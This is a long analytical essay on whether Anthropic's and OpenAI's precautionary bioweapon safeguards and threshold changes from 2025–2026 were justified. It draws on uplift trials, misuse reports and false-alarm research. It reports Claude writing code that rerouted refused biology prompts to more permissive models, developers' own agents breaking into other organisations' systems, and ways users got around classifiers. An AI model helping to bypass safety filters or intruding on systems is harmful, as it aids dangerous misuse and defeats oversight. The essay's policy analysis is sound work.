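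A lapse at Anthropic provided a poor test of the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. If those conversations led to no attack, that would be weak evidence for critics who say the classifiers make no difference, because people doing paid work for an AI company are not a fair sample of would-be attackers. Defenders can't credit the classifiers with keeping those conversations safe either, because the classifiers weren't running.

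### The laboratory trial as a test

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to an attempt to refute a precautionary designation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, helped fund the trial, even though it could have embarrassed those companies. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

Over 39 four-hour sessions, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. That result was consistent with a wide range of effects, but the trial did refute one prediction. In a companion study, biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. If the AI group's true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among its 77 members would have been about one in a million. The internet group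 also did worse than predicted, but its five successes among 76 people could plausibly be bad luck. The forecasters underestimated how hard the tasks were, but they also expected AI to more than double the success rate, and the trial showed no sign of that.

The forecasters had made this prediction, though. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said how well novices would do in such a trial, so the result could not contradict either company in the same way.

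The result is evidence against a large benefit, though it doesn't rule one out. Allowing for uncertainty about the internet group's true success rate, the completion figures are about four times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the rate. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 20%. The results on individual tasks are more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold benefit, and they gave an 85.5% chance that AI helps at least slightly with a typical task.

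Critics can also point to participants' experience with the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. In the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

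Defenders can reply that the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group completed that task, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. That comparison leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so the two groups may have been less evenly matched than random assignment had made them. Defenders can also argue that participants didn't get the most out of the models, since they had only four hours of training in using AI and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine.

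Participants in the trial also did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process, all of which a real attacker would have to do. Critics can say that these obstacles would stop most novices even with AI, while defenders can reply that the trial couldn't measure any help a model might give with them.

None of this shows that Anthropic was wrong in May 2025 to say it couldn't rule out the danger, because the trial hadn't started. But Anthropic had its best opportunity so far to reconsider Opus 4 when the results came out in February 2026. The company called the evidence ambiguous, which was reasonable for such a small trial, but it was less reasonable not to say what result would have been enough to justify removing the protections. A larger trial could then have settled whether to keep them.

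### What became of Opus 4's provisional status

Anthropic cleared Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 for ordinary safeguards, and OpenAI left o3 below High capability. These negative findings are the best reply to the charge that no result could have prevented a designation. By Popper's standard, Anthropic also took a bigger risk when it cleared Sonnet 4 than when it designated Opus 4, because anyone who convincingly showed that Sonnet 4 substantially helped novices would have proved the company wrong.

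Negative results soon became rarer. Anthropic put Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, and in July 2026 it wrote that it had also "conservatively treated" Sonnet 4.6 as having dangerous capabilities. The newer Sonnet models may have been more dangerous, or the tests may no longer have been able to clear any model. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic hasn't said what results would have cleared these models.

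GPT-5 is the best example for critics who call precautionary designations unfalsifiable. OpenAI gave it a precautionary designation mainly to prepare for future updates, so even strong evidence that GPT-5 was harmless would not have contradicted that reason.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it promised to keep evaluating the model and said that it might remove the protections. Three months later it released Opus 4.1 under the same standard "as a precautionary measure" (*System Card Addendum*, 2025). Its policy required a full set of new tests only if a model was much more capable on automated tests or if six months of improvements had accumulated, and Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests but referred readers to the May system card for the reasons behind the designation. It had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so the same question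 remained open for Opus 4.1.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a final answer for either model, or to have withdrawn its biological protections from any model after finding it safe. It came closest in a September 2026 report on misuse. The Western Journal's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as stating that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. But ASL-3 was designed mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and Anthropic didn't clear the older models of that danger in the report, so the statement isn't an admission of a false alarm.

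By then Anthropic had less reason to resolve the question. Its earlier policy required it to decide which safety level each model needed. The version it adopted in February 2026 still requires it to address whether a model has crossed a threshold. But in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released that April, Anthropic wrote that it would put less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out evaluations. "ASL-3" now refers to a set of protections rather than a level of danger. In July Anthropic added that once the necessary protections are in place, deciding exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold is "less consequential".

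The Opus 4 designation was provisional, and Anthropic let it become permanent without confirming it. That makes sense for a company deciding how to run its products, because finding out whether the designation was correct wouldn't change what it does. It is less satisfactory for anyone who wants to know the answer.

Evidence about false positives led Anthropic to change what it blocked, but not how it classified the models. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company reduced the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to cut false positives, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In November it released Fable 5.2, which blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger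 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said the safeguards were just as robust.

Anthropic's reasons for the safeguards changed too. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. In the September report, Anthropic wrote that it could no longer give the assurance about sophisticated users that it had given for its 2025 models. It was now saying about experts what it had said about novices in 2025. Even if a large trial proved that today's models don't help novices, Anthropic could keep many of the same safeguards because of experts. That wouldn't be dishonest, since these are different dangers and models have improved. But critics would reasonably want a separate test for each danger, because otherwise the safeguards could remain whatever evidence emerged against them.

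### From "hard to be confident" to "we judge"

CB-1 succeeds CBRN-3 for chemical and biological weapons. Like CBRN-3, it covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and the model must help people to make or obtain them *and* to deploy them. Depending on which 2025 wording we start from, Anthropic either made the threshold slightly harder to reach or settled the old inconsistency between "or deploy" and "and deploy".

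In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview had reached the CB-1 threshold. It thought the model could provide specific, actionable information that might save even experts a lot of time. An online summary of the system card, *Section 2*, turned this into "Threshold Likely Crossed", which is firmer than anything in Anthropic's conclusion. Readers who saw only the summary would have thought the company had made a positive finding.

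In a trial where participants wrote virology protocols, those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6. None produced a complete protocol. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the best group using Mythos Preview, an uplift of about 2.5×. That is close to Opus 4's uplift in its planning trial and below the 2.8× that Anthropic had considered acceptable there. The two trials involved different tasks, so the similar ratios don't mean that the models were equally useful. But they give critics a reason to doubt that written trials had produced clear evidence of danger by spring 2026.

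Anthropic kept its wording cautious for several months. In June it wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it took the same approach to Opus 5 in July. But in September it wrote of Mythos 5.1, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities".

The change from "treat" to "judge" matters because a decision to treat a model as dangerous can be sensible even if the model is harmless, but a judgement that it is dangerous would then be false. Jared Kaplan said in 2025 that Anthropic was not claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky. The company did make a claim about Mythos 5.1 itself, and a good enough trial could refute it.

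This is at most indirect confirmation of the 2025 designations. If Anthropic is right about Mythos 5.1, models reached the threshold within about a year and a half of the Opus 4 launch, and the company was right to start practising early. Opus 4 could still have been well below the threshold. The judgement is also Anthropic's own. According to its public summary of its tests, the company went back to "treating" a model as having CB-1 capabilities when it released the less powerful Sonnet 5.5, so its position on most of its models is still precautionary.

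### Whether Anthropic moved the goalposts

The accusation of moved goalposts is stronger for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic defined it as the ability to "significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make and deploy weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It judged that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold. But it conceded that on "a very literal reading" many models already gave significant help by making such teams more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording.

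It had done so by the end of May. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors changes in companies' terms, reproduces the new definition in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. It must enable a well-resourced team to do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

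Anthropic called this a clarification and said its past arguments that models had not crossed CB-2 would still apply. ConductAtlas pointed out that the company had made that judgement unilaterally, without redoing the earlier analyses. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new definition covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, not other ways it might help.

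The timing makes the change look worse. In June, shortly after the new definition appeared, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the April definition of CB-2, although the statement doesn't mention weapons worse than COVID-19. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold under the new wording, but admitted that the decision was much less clear than for earlier models. It would have struggled to explain the same conclusion under the old wording.

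Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It published its stricter interpretation in April, before it released Mythos 5, and compared the help it meant to continuous access to a world-leading expert. An older version of its policy used similar language, referring to helping a team of junior biologists approach the abilities of a state weapons programme. A threshold that many existing models had already crossed would also not have been much use for deciding when to add protections.

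Popper thought that scientists could amend a theory as long as the change made it easier to test. The new definition is a fair clarification of what Anthropic had meant, and it meets Popper's standard in one respect, because it is more specific about what a model would have to do. But it also requires more of a model, so Anthropic's claim that a model has not crossed CB-2 now rules out less and is harder to prove wrong. No responsible researcher would run the decisive test, which would be to see whether a team could design and deploy a novel weapon.

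Someone who wanted to exaggerate the danger would have kept the wording that Mythos 5 came close to satisfying. If Anthropic changed the wording to suit itself, it did so to avoid declaring a model dangerous, which is the opposite of crying wolf.

The independent reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed with Anthropic that the model probably had not crossed CB-2. But they noted that the decision might depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons, though it had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to assess other risks. An outsider could still have examined the published evidence and disagreed with the decision.

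Mowshowitz found a similar problem with the next model, Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agreed that it had not reached CB-2 but asked "what kind of higher number" would have changed Anthropic's mind. In the system card, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still bad at recognising which ideas were really new. Without a trigger fixed in advance, readers can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5, or an estimate of 30 working days, would have been enough.

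Anthropic had set numerical thresholds for its 2025 planning trial, including a fivefold uplift that was impossible to reach. Outsiders could find this mistake because Anthropic had published the number. A vague threshold might have been just as faulty, but nobody outside the company could have shown it.

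## What the absence of observed harm does and does not show

By December 2026, about 18 months after the release of Claude Opus 4, nobody had publicly linked a biological attack to a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time). In a speech that October, Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said that AI's potential to change the stakes on bioweapons was the misuse to which he would "attach greatest weight", but that it was "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. McCallum sees secret intelligence, so his statement is stronger evidence than a lack of news reports, though he might not mention a plot his officers were still investigating.

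The nearest thing to a counterexample is an alleged plot in India. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes a 2025 police investigation into a doctor and others who had allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to learn how to make ricin, a deadly toxin. It is unclear whether the tools' answers helped. Even if every allegation is true, ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so the plot could not have caused the kind of pandemic that Anthropic feared most.

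The lack of an attack counts against the developers' warnings only to the extent that the warnings gave us reason to expect one by now.

### Why a quiet period is hard to interpret

Terrorists rarely managed to use biological or chemical weapons before chatbots existed. One exception was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with sarin nerve gas on Tokyo's trains in 1995. European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024) therefore overstates the case when it says that terrorist groups had wanted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but had not managed to create them. Still, if attacks are this rare, most years will pass without one even if a model makes them several times more likely.

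Terrorists do use chatbots. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, analysed twelve violent plots in Europe and North America that chatbots had supported. Antonia Jülich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who described using AI for tactics and explosives. Some told her the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but she concluded that its use of AI "remains conventional", according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. ADF Magazine reported that neither Boko Haram nor the related group ISWAP had acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although their specialists found the chatbots' restrictions "manageable rather than prohibitive".

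The lack of biological attacks by Boko Haram is more informative than the lack of such attacks in general, because its members had a violent motive, access to the models and ways around the safeguards. But if they never seriously tried to make a biological weapon, we can't infer how much a model would have helped them.

Safeguards may also have prevented an attack. We can't tell from the absence of attacks, because there would be none whether the safeguards worked or were never needed. We also can't rerun 2025 and 2026 without Anthropic's classifiers. Counting blocked requests doesn't help either, because we don't know whether the people blocked would have carried on or succeeded.

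Critics can point to some cases in which the safeguards failed and no publicly known attack followed. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes ChatGPT users who asked in early 2026 how to spread pathogens through the air and how to make a measles outbreak resist the vaccine. Another user asked how to make ricin and mentioned killing his parents. ChatGPT gave them instructions. This is weak evidence that dangerous answers don't quickly lead to disaster, because there were only a few such users and they may have been testing the chatbot.

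Preparations for an attack may also go unseen. OpenAI banned those users but did not alert the authorities, and no federal law required it to. Any who were serious could have moved to another chatbot without anyone outside OpenAI knowing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that, to the company's knowledge, no private company had previously shared evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The public therefore heard little about possible preparations for more than a year after the Opus 4 launch partly because the companies published little.

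Even an attack could be hard to recognise. Anthropic noted that a deliberate release of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that already circulates naturally, would be difficult to tell from an ordinary outbreak. According to an analysis listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, investigators are still not fully ready to establish who is responsible for a biological attack. To link the attack to AI, they would also need evidence that the attacker had used a chatbot. But a catastrophe has probably not been missed, since people would notice an outbreak that killed thousands even if they misunderstood its cause.

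Critics say no harm has been observed because the models weren't much help, and this explanation has some independent support. A laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI. SecureBio and the think tank RAND examined transcripts from the trial and found that the models often gave novices incorrect advice. If that is typical, some would-be attackers may have failed because they trusted a chatbot.

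### What 18 quiet months are worth

To see how far the lack of an attack should change anyone's mind, we can ask how well different estimates of the risk predicted it. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack is p each year. The chance of 18 months without one is then

(1 − p)^1.5

The table applies this formula to four invented values of p. The last column shows how many quiet years it would take for the chance of such a long quiet period to fall to 5%, a conventional threshold for rejecting an estimate.

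| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of 18 months without one | Quiet years needed to reject the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.994 | About 750 |
| 2% | 0.97 | About 150 |
| 10% | 0.85 | About 28 |
| 50% | 0.35 | About 4 |

Eighteen months without an attack is some evidence against an estimate that the chance of an attack is 50% each year. If we had started out thinking that this estimate and an estimate of 2% were equally likely to be right, we should now give the 50% estimate a probability of about 27%. But if we had been evenly divided between a 2% risk and no risk at all, the probability of the 2% estimate would fall only from 50% to about 49%.

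The lack of an attack also gives Anthropic almost no evidence that its ASL-3 safeguards worked, because it would have been nearly as likely without them. Suppose the risk of an attack is 2% a year without safeguards, and safeguards remove 80% of it, leaving 0.4%. The chance of 18 months without an attack is then 99.4% with safeguards and 97% without them.

The calculation probably overstates what we've learned, since it assumes that an attack could have happened as soon as Opus 4 came out. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold covers attackers who have up to a year. If every attack takes a year to prepare, one could have happened only in the last six of the 18 months. The chance of seeing no attack is then 0.71 even if the risk is 50% a year, and 0.99 if it is 2%.

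Still, defenders would be wrong to say that a lack of attacks is never evidence, because each quiet year makes the higher risk estimates a little less likely. The chance of seeing no attack in ten years is 0.82 at a 2% yearly risk and 0.35 at 10%, so ten quiet years would count against a 10% estimate about as much as the record so far counts against a 50% estimate. But models change every few months, and the record of the 2025 models is weaker evidence about their more capable successors.

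Anthropic and OpenAI didn't publish a yearly chance of attack with their 2025 designations, and Amodei has said that he would bet against early attacks, so the absence of observed attacks barely weakens either company's stated position. It also doesn't bring the estimated risk below the level at which a minor precaution is worthwhile, which was 0.02% in the earlier invented example.

Jason Hausenloy, the policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, made a more dramatic forecast in September 2026. He said he anticipated "potentially" either another major AI hack or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. That forecast has a deadline, September 2027, so it is easier to check than "we cannot rule it out". But Hausenloy gave no probability, so a year without either incident would not clearly prove him wrong, and a major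 hack alone could fulfil the forecast.

### Models released with weaker safeguards

We could learn more from models at least as capable as Opus 4 in biology but with weaker protections. If those models also led to no attacks, ASL-3 protections could not be the reason.

OpenAI's o3 is one possible comparison. OpenAI released it in April 2025 without the High designation, and it led SecureBio's virology benchmark that June. By December 2026, o3 had been available for about 20 months with no publicly known attack, which slightly supports the critics. But one benchmark doesn't show that o3 could help a novice as much as Opus 4 could, and OpenAI could still monitor o3's users and ban them.

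Open-weight models are a better comparison, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's monitoring. In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, Steven Adler (2025), who previously led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, reports that Anthropic ran its own safety tests on an open model DeepSeek released in early 2025. Anthropic's leaders said it was the most concerning model they had tested, with few if any guardrails against sensitive bioweapons tasks, though it wasn't yet highly capable at them. Adler predicted that other developers would soon match Opus 4, some of them with weaker safeguards or freely downloadable weights. He acknowledged that Anthropic might be wrong about Opus 4's risks, in which case a matching model from DeepSeek wouldn't be very risky either.

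It is hard to say when an open model first matched Opus 4 in biology, partly because Ho and Berg found no published biological tests from DeepSeek or Alibaba. General improvements in open models make it likely they would catch up, but a model can be good at programming and still give bad advice about laboratory work.

Anthropic's misuse report provides indirect evidence. In it, Anthropic accuses seven laboratories based in China of secretly training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba alone collected more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, in a campaign aimed at models newer than Opus 4. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation could pass on dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology, and Claude's safeguards did not transfer. If this is right, Anthropic's classifiers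 protect only some of the models that have Claude's abilities. But Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants governments to worry about them, so outsiders should check its claims before relying on them.

Suppose open models reached the level of Opus 4 at the start of 2026. By December there would have been about 11 months without a known attack. The chance of that would be 98% if the yearly risk were 2%, and still 53% if the yearly risk were 50%. An attacker who needed a year would not have finished. The record of open models could eventually count strongly against the more dramatic forecasts, but it is still too short.

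Preparations are also harder to see in this comparison, because no developer has a record of the conversation when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer. We would know more about whether safeguards had prevented attacks, but less about whether anyone was planning one.

### The five biological cases in Anthropic's misuse report

Since attacks are so rare, we could learn more from attempts and other warning signs. Anthropic described five cases from 2026 in which it thought people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Its biological classifiers blocked only some of the work, but coverage of the report tended to overstate how much was blocked. Fox Business ran the headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and the subtitle of Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) credited the company with blocking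 "five concerning chats".

The safeguards did block the initial requests in the first case, which concerned a grant application for research on making chikungunya spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application was associated with a military research institute. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models from regions where the company does not offer Claude. It banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days and began using more permissive models for the biology prompts that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting because the operator had described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research.

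In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting highly lethal bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 4 for ordinary safeguards in May 2025. It judged that Claude's help had been limited and mostly clerical. If so, the case partly supports both of Anthropic's 2025 decisions, since the classifiers steered the researcher to weaker models that were not much use. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it is uncomfortable that a cleared model was used for weeks in research that could produce a virus with pandemic potential.

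The classifiers allowed most of the work in the other three cases. A customer of another covert reseller had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed this because the research aimed to weaken a virus. Two other researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, mainly to look for new medicines. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, so they weren't meant to block this work. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions.

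Anthropic said the cases were evidence that state institutions of concern were evading its controls for research with both peaceful and military uses, but not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats". It did not claim to have caught anyone making a weapon. It called the people involved "working scientists" and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". In a separate 30-day sweep, it found about 35 research efforts associated with what it called adversarial state institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science.

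Experts disagreed about how worrying the five cases were. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* reports that Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told Science that many or all of the experiments were basic biological research. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it would be a leap to infer a secret weapons programme. He pointed out that all the pathogens involved already threaten public health and that the US military also studies infectious diseases. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases, but was troubled that no US policy required it to look for such risks.

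Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays about risky virus research for the group Biosafety Now, thought his fellow scientists were too relaxed and objected that conscientious researchers would not hide their identities. Koblentz had considered this and thought the secrecy could indicate a weapons programme or simply a wish to use the best available tools. Anyone in a blocked region has to conceal their location to use Claude, so concealment alone is weak evidence of their purpose. The researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports, which is more suspicious because it wasn't necessary for access.

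Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said in remarks quoted by Wain-Hobson that he had seen no example in the report that researchers "couldn't have achieved without AI", though he thought AI put the methods within reach of more people. His point matters more for the 2025 designations, because CBRN-3 and High capability both concern people with only basic training. The people in these cases were trained scientists, several with links to well-equipped institutions. If an expert drafts a grant application faster with Claude, that is not evidence about whether a student could use it to make a pathogen.

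The cases therefore don't directly test the 2025 thresholds, but they do show that researchers wanted Claude's help with dangerous pathogens badly enough to evade Anthropic's controls. The danger in these cases is different from the one that prompted ASL-3. Digi24 quotes Filippa Lentzos, a security specialist at King's College London, as saying that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise instead of removing the need for it.

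Surveys of experts don't settle the question either. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. An expert who thinks today's models don't increase that risk, but expects models in 2028 to do so, could agree with that statement.

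### What happened with cyberattacks

Developers also took precautions against hacking, which later caused documented harm. Anthropic described a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude against government and defence targets, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software recognised the malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detectable. Criminals associated with the ShinyHunters group used AI to steal data from businesses and demand ransoms. Developers' own AI agents have also broken into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

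These events show that at least some warnings from AI developers come true. But they only partly vindicate the cyber precautions, because Anthropic found that attackers had used its widely available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, which have stricter protections. Those protections may have kept attackers away, or attackers may have found the ordinary models good enough.

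These incidents are even weaker evidence that the biological designations were justified. A break-in at a company by a developer's own agent shows what an AI system might do without a human attacker, whereas CBRN-3 and High capability concern how much a model helps a human novice. A hacker can also carry out a whole attack on a computer and find out within seconds whether a step has worked, while someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may wait days to discover a mistake.

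For the same reason, a jump in cyber capability is easier to detect than one in biology, as Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, pointed out in The Irish Times report.

The number of attackers matters even more. Suppose hackers make 10,000 attempts a year and AI raises their success rate from 1% to 3%. Successful attacks rise from 100 to 300 a year, and people soon notice. Now suppose someone makes a serious attempt at a biological attack once every 20 years, and AI raises the success rate by the same amount. Successful attacks also triple, but only from one every 2,000 years to about one every 670. A model could therefore help both kinds of attacker equally and, for decades, leave visible evidence only in cyberattacks.

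Conventional weapons fall somewhere in between. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Claude could help with the software for a physical weapon, but the group already had the hardware and the expertise to use it, unlike a novice trying to make a pathogen.

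## Whether repeated precautions cost credibility and useful work

In Aesop's fable, the villagers stop coming because the boy has lied to them. People who accuse AI developers of crying wolf usually assume that honest false alarms do the same damage. Researchers have tested that assumption for about forty years, often on weather warnings, with mixed results.

### What false alarms do to people's behaviour

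In the classic experiments, described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it and then threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less, judging by measures such as heart rate. But the volunteers could do nothing about the shock, so the experiments could not test whether people would ignore a warning they could act on. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) reports that, outside the laboratory, warnings about hazards with many false alarms have become less effective over time at prompting people to act early.

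Tornado warnings provide the best field evidence, because about three quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in US regions where false alarms were more common, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength. They measured casualties, not how people responded to warnings, so their evidence for a cry-wolf effect is indirect.

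Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a severe storm what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. If the false alarm ratio is in percentage points, as the size of the estimate suggests, a ratio 10 points higher went with about 18% lower odds of acting. But about 65% of people rated false alarms as rare (1 or 2 out of 10), although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. These impressions didn't predict whether people acted, which doesn't fit the fable well, since the villagers ignore the boy because they remember his false alarms. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result and noted that most earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect.

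A larger study did not find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. About 30% of them lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. The actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the average share was about 87%, and most counties were fairly close to it, so the surveys could easily have missed a modest effect.

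### The road-salting experiment

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) controlled the number of false alarms. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if it froze, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

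A computer aid advised the students each night, recommending salt at a different probability in each group. The table uses results for 354 participants from LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). A compliance score of 1.00 means people matched the advice no more often than a control group that never saw it.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
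|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms fell, but compliance rose only up to a point. The aid with the fewest false alarms missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and its advice had no overall effect on what people did. A forecaster who warns less often to protect their credibility can therefore end up giving advice that has no overall effect on people's decisions.

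The 20% setting gave the best advice even though nearly two thirds of its recommendations were false alarms, because a missed freeze cost five times as much as a night's salt. The imbalance between a miss and a false alarm is far greater for bioweapons, which is why the developers' decision rule also tolerates so many false alarms.

About half of the participants with an aid also saw the probability of freezing. They made better decisions, trusted the forecasts more (2.74 versus 2.49) and followed the advice more (1.12 versus 1.06). PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) publicised this as a lesson for the authorities. The gains were statistically significant but small, and average trust stayed in the lower half of the scale.

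Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*. In an online game, they gave people in the UK ten seasons of forecasts and asked how much they would pay each season for protection from extreme weather. In one group, about 57% of warnings in the first nine seasons were false, compared with 28% in the control group. People who had more false alarms showed a cry-wolf effect, offering less when warned. But this effect was small compared with that of the stated probability, and people still offered more when the forecast risk was higher.

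### How far the weather research applies

Someone who hears a tornado siren has to find shelter, and a family that has done this five times for nothing may not bother again. A safeguard such as ASL-3 requires no action from the public, and its classifiers work equally well whether or not anyone believes Anthropic. Repeated announcements of such safeguards could still do harm if people stop believing them, because Anthropic and OpenAI may one day need lawmakers, competitors or customers to act on a more serious warning.

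The developers' credibility is in one way more fragile than a weather forecaster's, because people in Alabama know that tornadoes are real even if the last ten warnings were false alarms, but nobody has seen a chatbot help a novice start an epidemic. It is also safer in one respect, because the public may never find out whether Claude Opus 4 could have helped an attacker, whereas the students in the salting experiment learned after every decision whether there had been a freeze.

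People also care why a warning was wrong. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, many distinguished a reasonable warning that didn't come true from one that was never justified. A warning can also be right about the hazard even if little damage follows. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes an extreme storm, with one wave of around 10 metres, and explains that damage in any one place also depended on factors such as the tide. Similarly, a model could be able to help an attacker even if no attacker ever used it.

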